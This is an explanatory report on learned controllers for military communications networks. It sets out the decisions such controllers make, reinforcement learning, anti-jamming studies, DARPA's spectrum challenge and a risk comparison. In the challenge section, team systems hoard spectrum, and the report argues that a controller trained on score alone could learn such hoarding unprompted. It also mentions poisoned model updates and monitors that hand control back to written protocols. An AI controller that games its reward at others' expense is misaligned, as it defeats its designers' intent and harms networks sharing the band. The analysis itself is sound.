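# Learned network controllers in military communications: the case for and against, testing by simulated wargame, and human control

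## Military networks and what a learned controller decides

A learned network controller is software that sets the routes, frequencies, transmit power or message priorities of a communications network by a rule derived from training. Older software follows a rule that an engineer wrote, and many military radios keep the settings that a signals officer gave them before the operation. The United States and Britain have both paid for research into learned controllers, mainly because battlefield conditions change faster than staff can reconfigure radios by hand. With a learned controller, nobody has to foresee every situation and write down what to do in it, but nobody can simply read the rule to find out what the software will do.

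### Tactical networks

A tactical network consists of the radio and satellite links that connect units, vehicles and drones in the field. Much of it has no masts or cables. When two radios are out of range of each other, a third between them passes the data on, so each radio (a "node") also serves as a relay for its neighbours. This arrangement is called a mobile ad hoc network, or MANET. *RFC 2501*, a description of such networks from the internet engineering community, notes that nodes move freely, so the links between them can change quickly and unpredictably, and that some links work in only one direction. It also notes that wireless links carry much less data than wired ones, and that their capacity varies. Relaying uses more of this limited capacity, because a packet that crosses three hops on a shared channel must be transmitted three times.

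The links also break often. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, in *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, call these conditions "denied, degraded, intermittent or limited-bandwidth", the military's term. They trace the breaks to the enemy, the environment (such as a mountain) and faults in the equipment or its set-up. Their example is a platoon leader who must report the platoon's position to a commander every minute from a place with patchy coverage. When reports fail to arrive, the commander's map becomes inaccurate, possibly with grave results. Soldiers often do not notice that their radio messages have stopped getting through. Some breaks are deliberate, as when a unit goes silent to stay hidden or a drone flies behind a ridge on a planned path.

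The enemy's main tool against radio is jamming, which means deliberately transmitting interference so that an opponent's radios can't be heard. Transmitting is also dangerous, because an enemy within range can pick up the signal, locate the transmitter with direction-finding equipment and fire at it. So a unit may have good reason to transmit briefly, at low power or not at all, even when more power would give a better link. Civilian network engineering has almost no comparable constraint.

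### The decisions, and the time each one allows

Somebody or something has to make six kinds of decision to keep a tactical network working.

| Decision | Options | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Which frequency to use, and when to leave it | Less than a second when interference shifts quickly |
| Power and modulation | How strongly to transmit, and how densely to pack the data into the signal | One transmission |
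| Route | Which neighbour gets the packet, or whether all of them do | One packet: from milliseconds to about half a second |
| Sending rate | How much data each source puts into the network | A few round trips, so seconds on slow links |
| Message priority | What goes first when the queue exceeds what the link can carry | Until the message goes stale: a minute, for a position report that repeats every minute |
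| Repair after damage | A new route, a backup link or new hardware | Seconds for a new route; for new hardware, as long as delivery takes |

Routing times can be calculated directly. A 1,000-byte packet occupies a one-megabit-per-second link for 8 milliseconds and a slow link of 16 kilobits per second for half a second. The evidence on how fast channels must be chosen is weaker. In Military Embedded Systems' *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026), Ashish Parikh writes that the spectrum changes at "subsecond timescales" and that waiting for an operator to diagnose the trouble and retune is impractical. Parikh has an interest in this conclusion because he is co-chief executive of Doodle Labs, which makes radios for drones. Still, his point is hard to dispute where a jammer follows the transmitter from channel to channel.

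Transmit power is hard to set against a jammer that reacts to signals. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, study a jammer that transmits only when it detects a signal above some threshold. A stronger signal is easier for the intended receiver to pick out, but also easier for the jammer to detect. The right power depends on the threshold, which the transmitter does not know and the jammer can change.

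People used to decide for themselves which messages had priority. Judd, Lorke and colleagues at the Australian and American army research laboratories report in *Upping the IQ of Army's Digital Communications* that digital messages now arrive over tactical radio in such volume, and so fast, that soldiers and commanders cannot sort them effectively without automated help. For network repair, Chan and colleagues distinguish temporary damage from lasting damage. Temporary jamming calls for switching frequency or rerouting traffic, while a destroyed relay calls for entirely new paths or a replacement. If the break will be short, they add, waiting may use the fewest resources.

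These decisions also interfere with each other. Raising the power on one link adds noise to neighbouring links, and routing around a jammed relay can overload another. Chan and colleagues repeat an older warning from the networking literature that software which tunes several of these functions together can produce routing loops and other unintended effects.

### Four kinds of control

In the oldest approach, staff assign frequencies, addresses and roles before an operation, and the radios keep them. Units add a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication, and they move down the list as each one fails. DARPA (2021), the American defence department's research agency, described current military networks as set up by hand, static, "prone to error" and hard to scale. Planning was also slow, but the U.S. Army reports that its communications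 office cut the time to plan and initialise a brigade's radios from four weeks to minutes. The result is still a fixed plan, which will be wrong as soon as the enemy jams one of its frequencies. DARPA's programme *Mission-Integrated Network Control* aims to replace manual configuration with software that finds a path for critical data across whatever communication, computing and storage resources are available.

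A hand-written adaptive protocol reacts to events by rules that engineers chose. Standard routing protocols such as OSPF and OLSR do this without any training. When a link disappears, the nodes exchange news of it and recompute the best routes. Parikh distinguishes radios that can use several bands from radios that change band by themselves when they detect interference. Even the second kind does not need training, because a single threshold in the code would be enough ("if more than a tenth of packets fail, change band"). A product described as "adaptive" may therefore be trained or hand-written.

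Kaviani, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCQ+*, show where the line between the two can run. They start from a protocol called CQ+, designed for mobile networks in which routes keep changing. For every destination and every neighbour, a node holds an estimate *h* of the number of hops through that neighbour and a confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, that the packet will get there. It prefers the neighbour with the smallest *h*(1 − *c*). Then it must choose whether to send the packet to that neighbour alone or to broadcast it to every neighbour, which is safer but fills the air with copies. CQ+ broadcasts with probability

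ε + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε),

where ε is a small minimum. With ε at 0.05, a node that has a confidence of 0.9 in its best neighbour broadcasts about 15 times in 100, and a node with a confidence of 0.2 does so about 81 times in 100. The estimates *h* and *c* change with every acknowledgement that comes back, or fails to, and the method for updating them descends from early work on learning. The formula that turns the estimates into an action, though, came from an engineer, and it looks at a single number.

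DeepCQ+ keeps the estimates but replaces the formula with a small neural network. This is the third kind of control, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Kaviani and colleagues trained their policy for 50 million steps in a simulated network of 12 nodes with one stream of traffic, then gave every node an identical copy. Each node makes its own decision for each packet it sends, using what it can observe locally.

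The fourth kind is the language-model agent, a large language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *IntAgent* (2026) is an example from civilian telecoms. An operator types what the network should achieve. Each response from the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, must be a thought, a tool call or a final answer. It produces as many thoughts and tool calls as the task needs, and the tools make the actual changes. The model relies on general training and a written prompt with a few worked examples. Unlike a reinforcement-learning policy, it has not been trained by trial and error on the network.

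In *Agentic RDZ* (2026), a group at Northeastern University tried agents of this type on real radio hardware. A 5G test network shared a band with an emulated satellite ground station that it was not allowed to disturb. One agent detected from live measurements that the test network was transmitting too strongly. Another chose a remedy that protected the station and kept the test running. The system then applied the remedy and checked that it had worked. The group discusses practical limits, including reasoning that can differ from one run to the next and the difficulty of turning a decision in words into a correct command.

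An agent of this kind can work with the faster controllers beneath it rather than replace them. O-RAN, an open design for civilian mobile networks, already splits control by speed. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes one controller for long-term optimisation and general guidance and another in which specialised programs make quick adjustments. The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) includes a design in which language-model agents interpret an operator's wishes and direct a hierarchy of such control loops, down to scheduling and power. A military network could combine all four kinds in the same way, with an initial plan, an agent that revises it, and learned or hand-written rules that handle the packets.

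### How a policy learns

Four terms describe any reinforcement-learning problem. The state is what the controller can observe about its situation. An action is something it can do next. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The reward is a number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize its sum over time.

In DeepCQ+, the state consists of *h* and *c* for the four best neighbours, how fast those values are changing, and how the current packet arrived. The two actions are sending to one neighbour and sending to all. The reward is a sum of three parts, with weights set by the designers: a gain when the node has helped to deliver a packet, a penalty when no neighbour acknowledges a transmission, and a penalty that varies with the number of neighbours that acknowledge it, since each of them now holds a copy. The reward doesn't include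 the chance that an enemy will locate the transmitter, so the policy isn't trained to stay silent to avoid detection.

Sagduyu and colleagues give their controller more to decide, namely channel, power and modulation together, and they compare several reward functions.

Training itself comes down to many small corrections. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q for each action in each state. Q is an estimate of all the reward that will follow if the controller takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. Suppose a radio can reach headquarters through a relay on a nearby hill or through a satellite, and suppose that a delivered packet earns 1 and a lost packet 0. After each attempt the software corrects the value of the action it took:

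Q ← Q + α(*r* + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is what the attempt now seems to have been worth minus what the software had expected.

Let Q for the relay be 5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. (On this scale a link that never lost a packet would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so 5 is a mediocre link.) The radio sends through the relay and the packet is lost, so *r* = 0. The best value in the next state is 4. The new value is

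5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4 − 5) = 5 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 4.86.

Whether the next packet takes another path depends on the satellite's value. If it is 4.9, the satellite now ranks above the relay, and a controller that picks the higher value will switch after a single loss. If it is 4.5, the radio stays with the relay, whose value would fall below 4.5 only after five losses in a row, provided the other numbers stay the same. With α at 0.5, one loss would lower the relay's value to 4.3, and the controller would switch in either case. A high learning rate lets the controller respond quickly to a jammer, but it also makes the controller overreact to a passing truck, because the formula does not distinguish between the two causes of loss.

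The correction applies only to the state in which it happened. If the state records whether the channel is noisy, a packet lost in noise does not change the relay's value in quiet conditions. A controller that always takes the option with the higher value gets no new data on the other, so it cannot detect when the other has improved. Learned controllers therefore sometimes try the option that seems worse, which is called exploration and can lose real packets in a live network.

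A table of Q values also becomes unmanageably large. If 20 radios each choose among 10 channels, there are 10²⁰ joint choices, even before counting power or routes. DAIS's *Reinforcement Learning for Military Network Control*, a summary of work by a British and American research alliance, lists the huge number of states and actions among the main obstacles, along with sudden changes in the surroundings and mathematical assumptions that real networks violate. The usual remedy is a neural network that estimates Q from a description of the state, so that the software can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Sagduyu and colleagues use a plain table when the state is a short list of jamming events and a neural network when it is a continuous measurement of received power. For its choice between one neighbour and all, DeepCQ+ directly adjusts the probabilities of the two actions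 instead of using Q values. The DAIS summary put its own techniques at readiness level 2 or 3 on the usual nine-step scale, somewhere between a worked-out concept and a first proof in the laboratory.

### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

Training can stop before the software goes into use, or it can continue there. A frozen policy still responds to events, because its inputs change and its outputs change with them. What stays the same is the mapping from one to the other. In a policy that goes on learning, the mapping itself shifts with experience, so the controller at the end of a week is no longer quite the one that somebody tested at the beginning. (Mixtures exist. If DeepCQ+'s neural network stays as training left it, the estimates *h* and *c* that feed it still move with every acknowledgement.)

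Controllers that learn during use came before those trained in advance. In 1993, Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, put a learner in every node of a simulated network. Each node kept a table of estimates of how long a packet would take to reach each destination through each neighbour. Whenever it sent a packet, the neighbour returned its own estimate of the time remaining, and the node corrected the entry. In a grid of 36 nodes, the method reacted quickly when the experimenters cut links or raised the load. When they lowered the load again, it adapted much more slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. The nodes had learned to avoid the congested centre and rarely tried it again, so they had little chance to discover that the congestion had cleared. Random exploration would have helped, but Boyan and Littman point out that packets sent the wrong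 way lengthen the queues for other packets, and that in a network that keeps changing, exploration never ends.

Park, Manfredi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning to Generalize Forwarding Strategies for Diverse Mobile Wireless Networks* for training before deployment. Online learning takes time to converge, they say, and the network performs poorly until it does. The problem is worst in sparse networks, where nodes seldom meet and so have little to learn from, and small devices may lack the computing power to learn online. They train their own policy in advance on a range of simulated settings, with 80,000 time steps in each. If a new setting differs too much from these, they fine-tune the policy on a small sample. In their tests they used 1,000 steps of data from one city's roads, then ran the result in 18 scenarios across two cities. Their argument seems strong for tactical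 networks, which are often sparse and short of computing power, but it assumes that the sample resembles later conditions, which an opponent can deliberately change.

How closely a person can supervise a learned controller depends partly on what it controls. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the software takes it. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the software acts without anyone approving or monitoring it. A relay on the one-megabit link above can forward up to 125 packets a second, too many for a person to approve the routing of each one, but a language-model agent that proposes a new frequency plan can wait for a person to approve it.

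## The case for letting a learned controller run the network

The argument for fielding learned controllers has four premises:

1. Battlefield conditions change faster than people can reconfigure a network.
2. Fixed plans and hand-written rules cope badly with the changes, or follow patterns that an enemy can predict.
3. Learned controllers do better in relevant tests.
4. The risk they add is smaller than the risk of a network that fails.

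The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if staff are too slow but a hand-written protocol does as well as a trained one, an army should use the hand-written one, because engineers can read it.

### Whether people are too slow

When DARPA started Mission-Integrated Network Control (MINC) in 2021, it complained about manual set-up and said that nothing could yet control a group of interconnected networks while they were in use. It called the existing networks "stove piped", meaning that each works separately, so a unit that loses its radio link can't count on its traffic switching to a satellite automatically. Commercial operators already separate the devices that forward data from the software that decides where it goes (software-defined networking), but mostly with equipment of one kind. DARPA wanted to do this for a mixture of old and new military systems, under a single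 secure layer of control.

DARPA's page for *MINC* lists three things to build: an overlay that gives the software access to every available network, a way to manage configuration and traffic across them, and a way to determine which information a mission needs most. The third goes well beyond routing, since the software would also rank commanders' information.

In October 2024, BAE Systems (2024) announced a $6 million contract for the programme's second phase, following its work on the first. Its research group is to continue developing software that anticipates and adapts to network changes. Neither the announcement nor DARPA's programme page reports a test result, so for now MINC is better evidence that such software is needed than that it works.

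The premise is hard to deny for decisions that take less than a second, but it supports automation in general, which does not have to be learned. The routing protocol OSPF, for example, is automated but not learned. DARPA does not say in its descriptions of MINC that the software must be trained, nor does BAE Systems in its announcement, so a hand-written optimiser would fit their wording equally well.

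The case for learning is strong only for tasks where nobody knows a good general method. Supporters can argue that nobody can write a rule for every situation, but engineers don't have to, because one general method can cover many situations. OSPF, for example, uses one method to compute the shortest path through any network.

### Whether fixed plans and written rules fail

Fixed settings can fail almost completely against a jammer that reacts to signals. In a single-channel simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues, a radio fixed at full power received a total reward of 429 over 20,000 training episodes, because it triggered the jammer every time. The learned controller received 36,552 by learning how much power it could use without being detected.

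But this comparison makes fixed settings look worse than they are. In the version of the test where the jammer measures power without error, a radio fixed at 19% of full power would never have triggered it. By the study's formula, that radio would have scored about 30,700, or 84% of the learned controller's total. The jammer's threshold isn't known in advance, but a short hand-written rule, such as lowering the power until the jamming stops, would get the radio near the right level. The test therefore shows that full power works badly against this jammer, but it is much weaker evidence that a radio needs training to avoid triggering it.

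Rules written for one kind of network can also work badly on another. TCP Cubic, a standard method for deciding how fast a computer sends data over the internet, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. This is usually right on a wired network, but on a radio link the packet may have been lost to noise, and slowing down then wastes scarce capacity. Galliera, Zaccarini and colleagues (2023) add in *Learning to Sail Dynamic Networks* that methods which watch for delay instead of loss have a similar fault, because a change of route can alter the delay without any congestion. These are good reasons not to use civilian rules on tactical networks, but they don't count against rules that engineers wrote for tactical networks, such as Mockets, which appears in the tests below.

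That leaves predictability. A radio that changes frequency in a recurring pattern gives a jammer something to learn, and the jammer can then be waiting on the next channel. But a hand-written rule need not have a pattern. The obvious alternative is uniform random hopping, in which the radio picks every channel with equal probability and ignores its own past choices. Suppose there are *K* channels and the jammer can hit *M* of them at a time. Let *h*(*k*) be the probability that it hits channel *k*. These probabilities add up to *M*, so the chance that it hits the radio is

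(1/*K*) × Σ *h*(*k*) = *M*/*K*,

however cleverly the jammer distributes its effort. With 16 channels and one jammed, the radio loses one packet in 16. The result holds only if the jammer must choose before it hears the transmission. A jammer that can detect a signal and follow it within the same hop defeats random hopping unless the radio hops faster.

Learned hoppers are more likely to be predictable, because training teaches them to prefer good channels. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, warn that a transmitter can appear to perform well while it keeps returning to channels that a jammer has learned to expect. For example, suppose a radio uses one of 16 channels half the time and divides the rest of its time evenly among the others. A jammer that targets that channel with probability 0.6 and spreads its remaining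 effort evenly will hit the radio 31% of the time, about five times as often as it would hit a random hopper.

Random hopping has drawbacks too. It wastes transmissions on noisy or occupied channels, and it can't exploit patterns in the jammer's behavior. In a two-channel test by Sagduyu and colleagues, the jammer stays on its channel 80% of the time after a hit and leaves it 80% of the time after a miss. A random hopper at full power would meet this jammer in half of all time slots, while a radio that switched channel in every slot would meet it in only one slot in five, although a jammer that noticed the alternation would soon counter it. A learned controller could therefore be useful if it found such patterns, or the better channels, without developing exploitable patterns of its own. Researchers need to compare it with uniform random hopping to tell whether it does.

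### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

DARPA held a large public test of automatic radios from 2016 to 2019. More than 30 teams set out to build radio networks that could share a band with unfamiliar networks and use it better than a fixed division would. According to DARPA (2019), 19 teams reached the first preliminary event, where their designs played 475 matches without human help. The next year DARPA raised the number of radios in a match from 15 to 50. The matches ran in Colosseum, an emulator DARPA built for the competition. To pass, the radios had to outperform manual allocation of the spectrum.

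By that standard the challenge succeeded. IEEE Spectrum reports that in some matches of the final, the radios of five teams carried over 200 or 300 per cent more data than today's rigid bands allow. It is much less clear how much of this gain came from learning. Some teams wrote rules that tried to cover every situation a radio might face, others used machine learning, and a few combined the two. The winner, GatorWings from the University of Florida, beat the runner-up by one point. It used basic reinforcement learning to make the most of each pocket of free spectrum, and DARPA (2019) described the team's engine as one step beyond basic rule-based systems.

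A one-point margin would be little evidence about learning even if the two teams had differed in nothing else, and they differed in many other ways. IEEE Spectrum reports that members of GatorWings said they had spent two years building and understanding their radios, and each of them had 20 years' experience in radio engineering. Fixed allocation is also a weak baseline for testing learning, because any competent sharing protocol should beat it when some bands are idle. The challenge is good evidence that automatic sharing beats a fixed plan, but it didn't isolate the contribution of training.

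The radios had to collaborate, but the prizes went to the teams with the most points, and two of the top three designed their systems accordingly. When GatorWings' system recognised that it was sharing the band with the strongest other teams, it entered a "Competition Mode" and hoarded spectrum at their expense. Zylinium, which came third, had a "Hulk Mode" with the same effect. According to IEEE Spectrum, the teams saw that they needed to outscore their rivals and developed systems to do so. The article does not report that either mode emerged from training.

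The episode still matters for learned controllers, because training favors whatever raises the reward, just as the competition favored whatever raised a team's score. If a team had trained a controller on that score alone, hoarding would have raised the controller's reward whenever it raised the team's score, and the controller could have learned to hoard without an engineer thinking of it.

Paul Tilghman, who ran the challenge for DARPA, stressed that the end of such a competition does not mean the technology is ready for the market.

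### Congestion, priorities and routes

Tests of individual network functions are more informative because they can directly compare a trained rule with a written one. Galliera and colleagues trained a controller called MARLIN to decide how much unacknowledged data a sender may have in transit. It can adjust this limit every 100 milliseconds, and its reward falls when capacity goes unused or packets have to be resent. They tested it in emulation, running real network software over artificial links. The connection began on a satellite link of one megabit per second and moved after ten seconds to a radio link with about a quarter of the capacity and up to 3% random packet loss.

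MARLIN sent a 600-kilobyte file in 19.3 seconds on average, 13% less time than the 22.2 seconds TCP Cubic took. Mockets, the hand-written method designed for tactical networks, averaged 10.59 seconds. The link changed at the ten-second mark, so if that was counted from the start of the transfer, Mockets had probably sent most of the file before the change. But with 3% loss on the radio link, MARLIN resent only about 12 packets per transfer, compared with 53 for TCP Cubic and 142 for Mockets.

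Which of these a unit should prefer depends on its other needs. Mockets is aggressive and shares a link badly with other traffic, and extra transmissions give an enemy more to detect. But a platoon that must get one file out before its satellite link fails would choose Mockets. Mockets also had an advantage in the test, because Galliera and colleagues set its sending limit to match the capacity of each link, before and after the switch, which an operator in the field might not manage. The learned controller was faster than TCP Cubic, a weak baseline given the faults the researchers themselves describe, but it was not faster than Mockets, a strong one. They describe the results as promising but limited to one training scenario.

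Craggs, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested SMARTNet, an experimental Australian system that decides which messages a node sends first, against a stronger baseline. In *Use of Reinforcement Learning for Prioritizing Communications in Contested and Dynamic Environments*, they searched systematically for the best fixed priorities and compared three learned versions with them in simulations of 13 or 40 nodes. The score was the sum of penalties for information that had not reached its destination, with weights based on expert advice.

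In one version, the learned controller gave each message a priority as it arrived. In the other two, it filled in a table of priorities for different kinds of message (60 entries in the basic table, 180 in the extended one), and the system applied the table just before sending. Engineers chose the table's categories, such as the message's age and whether its sender had recently called for help, so training set only the priorities. The results below are percentage reductions in the total penalty; a negative figure means the learned version did worse than the fixed priorities.

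| Congestion and size | Priority for each message | Basic table | Extended table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 13 nodes | 72.5% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Low, 40 nodes | 49.0% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Medium, 40 nodes | −1,400% | −166% | −50% |
| High, 13 nodes | −59% | 10% | −57% |

A result of −1,400% means a penalty 15 times as large as the baseline's. The large gains all came under low congestion, where priorities matter least because most messages get through anyway. The pattern may partly reflect the training. Craggs and colleagues trained the basic table on 13-node networks with medium and high congestion. It won narrowly under high congestion at that size and lost heavily under medium congestion with 40 nodes. They suggest that the controllers needed more training and more information about their surroundings. (Their summary does not quite match their table: it credits the gain of about 73% to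 networks with many nodes, where the table has 13.)

The evidence for learned control looks stronger in routing. Shen, Xie and Li (2025), in *Intelligent path selection algorithm for tactical communication networks*, emulated a network of 47 nodes and 61 links with command posts, sensors and artillery units. Their controller sets the weights that determine routes, based on how the state of each link has changed over time and how the links connect. It delivered about as much data as OSPF in light traffic, but up to 23% more in the heaviest traffic, and 35% more when three backbone links had also failed.

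OSPF is a fair baseline because networks use it. In the test with three broken links, the new controller beat a plain learned router by 25%, which puts the plain router only about 8% ahead of OSPF. Most of the gain over OSPF therefore came from the controller's particular design rather than from learning itself. The controller also ran on powerful hardware, taking 3.9 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor, and it worked from a central view of the whole network, which a jammed force in the field may not have.

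### Learning against jammers

The anti-jamming studies of 2025 and 2026 come closest to the military problem, and all the results below come from mathematical models of radios and jammers. When Sagduyu and colleagues gave their single radio a second channel, the learned controller earned a total reward of 43,737, compared with 22,195 for a radio that changed channel periodically and kept its other settings fixed. The learned controller could also lower its power and change its modulation, which the comparison radio could not, so the study does not show how much of the advantage came from choosing channels well. The study also did not test a radio that changed channels at random.

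The same group then simulated swarms of up to ten pairs of radios that had to avoid one another as well as the jammer, in *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025). Each pair chooses its own channel and power from what it can measure locally. A central program, needed only during training, also receives the total power on every channel and the state of the jammer, and uses them to calculate how much each pair contributed to the result.

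They first compared the learned swarm with an ideal in which every pair knows where the jammer is and no two pairs share a channel. The swarm came close to this ideal when there were plenty of channels, but fell further behind with four channels for ten pairs. With so few channels, the ideal keeps six of the pairs silent because it maximises total throughput. In a more realistic version, where distant pairs could share a channel, the swarm beat two simple rules by more than 50%. One rule prefers channels that have worked well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and the other stays on its channel until it detects interference. Both transmit at full power when a channel seems quiet, which is a poor tactic against a jammer that listens for strong signals. The comparison again left out uniform random hopping.

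The omission is most obvious in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, in which Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026) simulated a drone that hops among 16 channels while a jammer uses counts of its past moves to predict the next one. The reward includes a small bonus for using the channels evenly. By the end of training, the drone used all 16 almost equally, and it had avoided the jammer on 96.3% of hops when the jammer was stronger than the signal and 97.3% when it was weaker. Grekhov and colleagues conclude that the controller learned uniform random hopping on its own.

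If it did, the drone could have had the same policy without training, from a random number generator. But the results don't fit random hopping well. Random hopping would avoid a single jammed channel 93.75% of the time. The study's progress figures seem to be running totals. If so, the jammer hit the drone 42 times in the first 600 hops and only twice in the next 800, where a random hopper would have taken about 50 hits. Equal use of the channels doesn't show that the hopping was random, since a radio that cycles through all 16 in order also uses them equally and is perfectly predictable. Either the controller found a weakness in the jammer or the simulated jammer performed poorly. A run with a random hopper would have shown which explanation is right.

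Other claims in the study also need caution. Grekhov and colleagues write that light error correction brings the loss of 100-kilobit packets below one in a hundred billion, but their own table shows a loss of about 12% for the same coding. They also say that the system needs no shared keys or synchronisation. But a receiver has to know which channel to listen on, and if the jammer can't predict the next channel, the receiver can't either unless the two radios share information the jammer lacks. The simulation doesn't test this, because it counts a hop as a success whenever the jammer misses.

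Chen and Zhou take random hopping more seriously, measuring a learned hopper's exposure by how far its chance of a hit exceeds *M*/*K*, the random hopper's chance. One version of their controller has a limit on that chance in every time slot. When the learned preferences would exceed the limit, the software reduces the probability of choosing each channel according to its predicted risk, changing the preferences no more than necessary. If even the safest channel is over the limit, the software uses the channels with the lowest risk and records the violation.

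Learning which channels are good while penalising the radio for being predictable is a sensible way to combine the two approaches. But the guarantee depends on a strong assumption, that the radio knows the probability that the jammer will attack each channel. It does in the model, because the jammer's prediction is public. A real radio would have to estimate that probability against an opponent who wants the estimate to be wrong. The headline results also compare different learners with each other. The combined controller kept 95.5% of a specialised learner's gain in conditions that suited that learner, and avoided 77.7% of its losses in conditions that did not.

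These studies make it plausible that learning helps against jammers that follow patterns and on channels of unequal quality. They do not establish that it beats a well-designed hand-written defence, because most of the baselines are weak. None of the tests in this section took place in the field, and none of the sources describes a learned controller in service, though armed forces may have fielded one without disclosing it.

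### Whether the added risk is worth taking

The studies measure how much data gets through and how often, and hardly touch on what a controller might break. So the last premise rests mostly on reasoning. A simple comparison helps. Let *p* be the probability that a conventionally controlled network fails during a mission, *q* the probability that a network with a learned controller fails in the same ways, and *L* the cost of such a failure. Let *r* be the probability of a new fault that only the learned controller could cause, and *H* its cost. The learned controller is worth fielding if

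(*p* − *q*)*L* > *rH*.

In an invented example of heavy jamming, *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.05. The new fault would then have to do more than four times as much harm as an ordinary failure to outweigh the benefit. In quiet conditions, with *p* at 0.02, *q* at 0.01 and *r* unchanged, it would have to do only more than a fifth as much. The claim that a failed network is the greater danger is therefore persuasive only where the network is likely to fail anyway.

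A critic can answer that *H* may be very large. If every node runs an identical copy of the policy, as in DeepCQ+, one flaw can affect all of them at once, whereas a signals officer's mistake may stay local. Training that continues in the field also gives an enemy something new to attack. In the simulated network in *EdgeAgentX* (2025), up to a fifth of the nodes send poisoned updates to the shared model. An average gain can also hide losses in particular conditions. In the SMARTNet table, the extended version does 3.5% better than fixed priorities on average across four conditions, but worse in two of them.

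The best reply is to limit what the controller may do. DeepCQ+ only chooses between sending a packet to one neighbour and sending it to all of them, and the SMARTNet tables only set the order of messages. A force can also keep the hand-written protocol installed and add runtime assurance, a simple monitor that hands control back to the protocol when the learned controller is about to break a set limit. These measures reduce both *r* and *H*, but they also give up some of the benefit, because limiting the harm a controller can do usually limits the good it can do. The monitor also works only if it can detect the fault. It is easy to detect that no packets are arriving, but harder to detect that packets are arriving with the urgent ones last.

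If this is right, learned controllers are best tried first on a network that is already failing. A unit whose hand-written protocol has lost the link to headquarters has little to lose by letting a learned controller look for another way to reconnect, provided that the search doesn't reveal the unit's position or disrupt its neighbours. Leaving the controller in charge when the hand-written protocol works would require much better evidence about *r* and *H* than these studies provide.

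## How a learned controller can fail in war

A learned controller can fail in at least six ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others. Several of these failures also affect hand-written software, so they count against learned controllers only where training makes the failure more likely, more harmful or harder to repair. The evidence is mostly indirect, coming from simulations, a board game, civilian telecoms and two large outages in networks that ran ordinary software.

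### Conditions that training left out

A neural network gives an output for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the output alone may not show that the situation is new. An engineer who writes rules by hand can include a default for cases she didn't foresee, such as "otherwise keep the current route", but a trained policy has no such default unless somebody builds one around it.

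Suppose designers train a policy on moving radios with no jammer. Acknowledgements usually stop because a neighbour has moved out of range. The policy learns to respond by broadcasting the packet to all neighbours, which works well because one of the others may still have a path. In battle, the acknowledgements stop because of a jammer. Broadcasting now adds transmissions to a jammed channel and gives a direction finder more transmissions to locate. Longer training on the same inputs wouldn't help, because they are identical in both cases even though the right action differs. The policy would need another input, such as the noise level on the channel.

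The hand-written CQ+ formula has the same weakness, because it broadcasts more as confidence falls, whatever caused the losses. An engineer can work that out from the formula before deployment, but with a neural network somebody has to think of the case and test it.

Even an ordinary change in conditions, such as a larger network, can make a learned controller perform badly. SMARTNet's basic priority table, trained on 13-node networks, did much worse than fixed priorities under medium congestion on 40 nodes, though too little training may also have contributed.

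A test on real hardware gave a more encouraging result, within narrow limits. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) equipped a small wheeled robot with a jamming detector trained on labelled recordings of ordinary Wi-Fi traffic and of interference. After three positive readings in a row, the robot moved its traffic to a second Wi-Fi connection that it kept open in another band. Recovery took 141 milliseconds on average, and the robot's path error was 78.9% lower than with a single radio that had to leave one network and join the other. The switch was quick because of the spare connection, which needs no learning. The jammer was easy to handle, since it sent a steady tone that lasted five seconds and stayed in one band. Barajas and colleagues did not test a jammer that follows the link across bands, which they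 acknowledge can defeat this kind of defence.

Supporters of learning can answer that a controller that keeps learning will adjust to whatever it meets. Sagduyu and colleagues conclude from their simulations that reinforcement learning adapts rapidly and keeps data rates high as channels and jamming policies change. But in war the controller has to adapt within minutes, and the number of trials it needs can be very large. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, simulated a radar against a jammer that chose its frequencies by a fixed rule from the last two pulses. A deep Q-network, the type of learner that Sagduyu and colleagues use for measurements of received power, needed about 200,000 pulses to reach a consistently good signal. When the jammer's rule was partly random, it needed 1.2 million.

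The simulated radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, so 200,000 pulses take a little over three minutes. A radio that gets one piece of feedback per packet would need 27 minutes to get that much feedback on the one-megabit link of the earlier examples, and more than a day on the 16-kilobit link. Radars and radios pose different problems, so these figures only indicate a scale. A learner designed around the jammer's likely behaviour needed far fewer pulses, about 1,200 for the fixed rule and 2,200 for the rule that includes chance. However, Liu and colleagues assume that the radar can identify what the jammer did in every pulse and knows how much history the jammer's rule uses. Continued learning therefore works well against slow changes, but against fast ones only where the designers already know a lot about the enemy.

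### An enemy who learns the habits

In that simulation, the radar could learn the jammer's behaviour because the jammer followed a fixed rule based on recent events. A frozen hopping policy is also a fixed rule, and if it depends on recent events, an enemy can try to learn it in the same way.

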